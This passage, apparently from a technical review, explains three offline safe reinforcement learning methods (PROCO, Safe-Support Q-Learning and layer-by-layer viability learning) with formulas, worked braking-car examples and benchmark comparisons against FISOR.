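Costs fell by 79 to 94 percent. Xue and colleagues report this as an improvement of "over 400%" because they measure the drop as a percentage of the cost limit. Imitating safe records alone was unsafe on every task.

The safer policies also achieved much less. With PROCO, FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and on six of the 17 tasks it was 0.03 or lower. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from robots that hardly attempt the task. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that PROCO almost never accepted a state that the fully informed version of FISOR rejected. Nearly all its errors were states it rejected needlessly.

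Each part of the method contributed to safety. The average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51 without the instruction to be cautious, to 1.45 without the checks on the cost function, and to 1.27 without the dynamics models. One alternative language model did about as well as the original, but another raised the cost to 0.97. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the cost function instead.

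PROCO needs someone to describe the danger in terms of what the robot observes, and it doesn't yet work with camera images. The description resolves the two-worlds problem by identifying which unvisited states are hazardous, but the learner still can't recognize dangers that the description omits. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO never makes the learner accept a recorded state that the original method would have rejected, however inaccurate the dynamics models are. This guarantees very little if the original method accepts everything.

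### Staying close to a safe behaviour policy

Lim and colleagues' method, Safe-Support Q-Learning, needs no examples of danger, real or imagined. It assumes that a safe policy is already available and learns only from that policy's data. This *behaviour policy* doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements.

Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimates with the highest value of any action in the next state, even if that value belongs to an action nobody has tried. Lim and colleagues replace this maximum with a weighted combination:

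target = r + γλ ln Σ π̃(a | s′) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ),

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, and the sum runs over all actions a in the next state s′. The weight π̃(a | s′) is the behaviour policy's probability for each action, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. The constant λ determines how strongly the behaviour policy influences the result.

Suppose the weights near an obstacle are 0.99 for braking and 0.01 for holding speed. Braking has a value of 1, and the network wrongly gives holding speed a value of 3. Ordinary Q-learning would use 3. With λ = 1, the new formula gives about 1.06, so the error has almost no effect. With λ = 0.1, it gives 2.54, so most of the error remains.

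The finished policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π̃(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). With the same figures and λ = 1, the car would hold its speed in about 7 percent of cases, compared with the 1 percent implied by that action's weight. At λ = 0.1, it would do so almost every time. Safety after training therefore depends on λ and the accuracy of the learned values, as well as on the behaviour policy.

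Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In FrozenLake, a learner crosses a grid of 16 squares, some of which are holes. Falling in brings no penalty, and the training data contained no falls. Both ordinary Q-learning and the new method improved on the behaviour policy, but the new method learned faster and more consistently. It also gave lower values to actions near the holes, where ordinary Q-learning's estimates were too high.

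The other problem was balancing a pole on a cart, where a tilt of more than 9 degrees counted as unsafe. When only two actions were possible, the method learned to balance the pole perfectly, while most of the comparison methods failed or were unstable. It also did well when the force could vary continuously and the behaviour policy imitated a hand-designed controller. For most levels of reward, it tilted the pole less than the other methods.

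The method performed poorly when the force could vary and the behaviour policy came only from stored records. The network copied the recorded behaviour imperfectly, and the resulting policy was too cautious. Some of the other methods earned more reward by extrapolating beyond the records, the risk Lim and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Lim and colleagues concede that a small chance of unsafe visits remains in practice, because a network that imitates safe records can still give some probability to actions that lead out of the safe set. So they don't let such a policy act during training, but use it only in the formula and learn from the stored records.

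### Shrinking a candidate safe set

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with every state that is not itself hazardous and removes the irrecoverable ones in rounds. Each round keeps a state only if some action leads from it to a state in the current set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the system can avoid harm for at least k more steps. Many of the methods described earlier instead start with a small safe region and expand it.

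For the braking car at 80 km/h, the first layer removes all states within 10.1 m of the obstacle, because even a braking car covers that distance in half a second. The next five layers raise this limit to 18.2, 24.3, 28.4, 30.6 and 30.9 m. Further layers change nothing, because the limit has reached the car's stopping distance. Each layer makes only a yes-or-no classification, so the method avoids the discounting that made an irrecoverable turbine state look safe.

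With recorded data, a network has to learn each layer. A recorded step counts as a success if it contains no violation and ends in the previous layer's set. A state remains if the network estimates that at least 10 percent of the recorded behaviour there would succeed.

A later layer can remove an irrecoverable state that an earlier layer wrongly kept, but it can't restore a safe state that an earlier layer wrongly removed, because layers only remove states. Wrong removals can also spread. Suppose a car that can't stop is driving through a narrow passage and the network wrongly rejects one stretch of it. The stretch before it then has no accepted continuation, so the next layer may remove that too. To limit this, Wang and Zhang keep any recorded state in layer k if at least k steps without a violation follow it in the record. Without this protection, the final policies earned less reward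 and had higher costs.

They tested the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. Their method and FISOR trained on the same 200,000 recorded steps.

| Measure | Layer-by-layer method | FISOR |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true safe set | 99.34% | 94.48% |
| Unsafe states accepted | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Safe states rejected | 0.62% | 5.52% |

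FISOR was overcautious here, whereas in Ant Circle it accepted too much. The difference is that these records contained violations, which Wang and Zhang's method also needs. With only safe records, every step would count as a success in the first layer, so the network would not learn to remove any states. The same would happen in every later layer, and the final set would still include all the irrecoverable states.

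The method uses a network to rate each action that an imitation policy proposes. If the rating is too low, it tries small variations of the action and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. Given records with violations, the method did well on 17 benchmark tasks, a different selection from PROCO's. Its average cost was 0.04 on the eight robot tasks and 0.03 on the nine driving tasks, where the limit was again 1, compared with 0.17 and 0.38 for FISOR. It also earned more reward than FISOR, averaging 0.56 against 0.43 on the robot tasks and 0.58 against 0.40 on the driving tasks.
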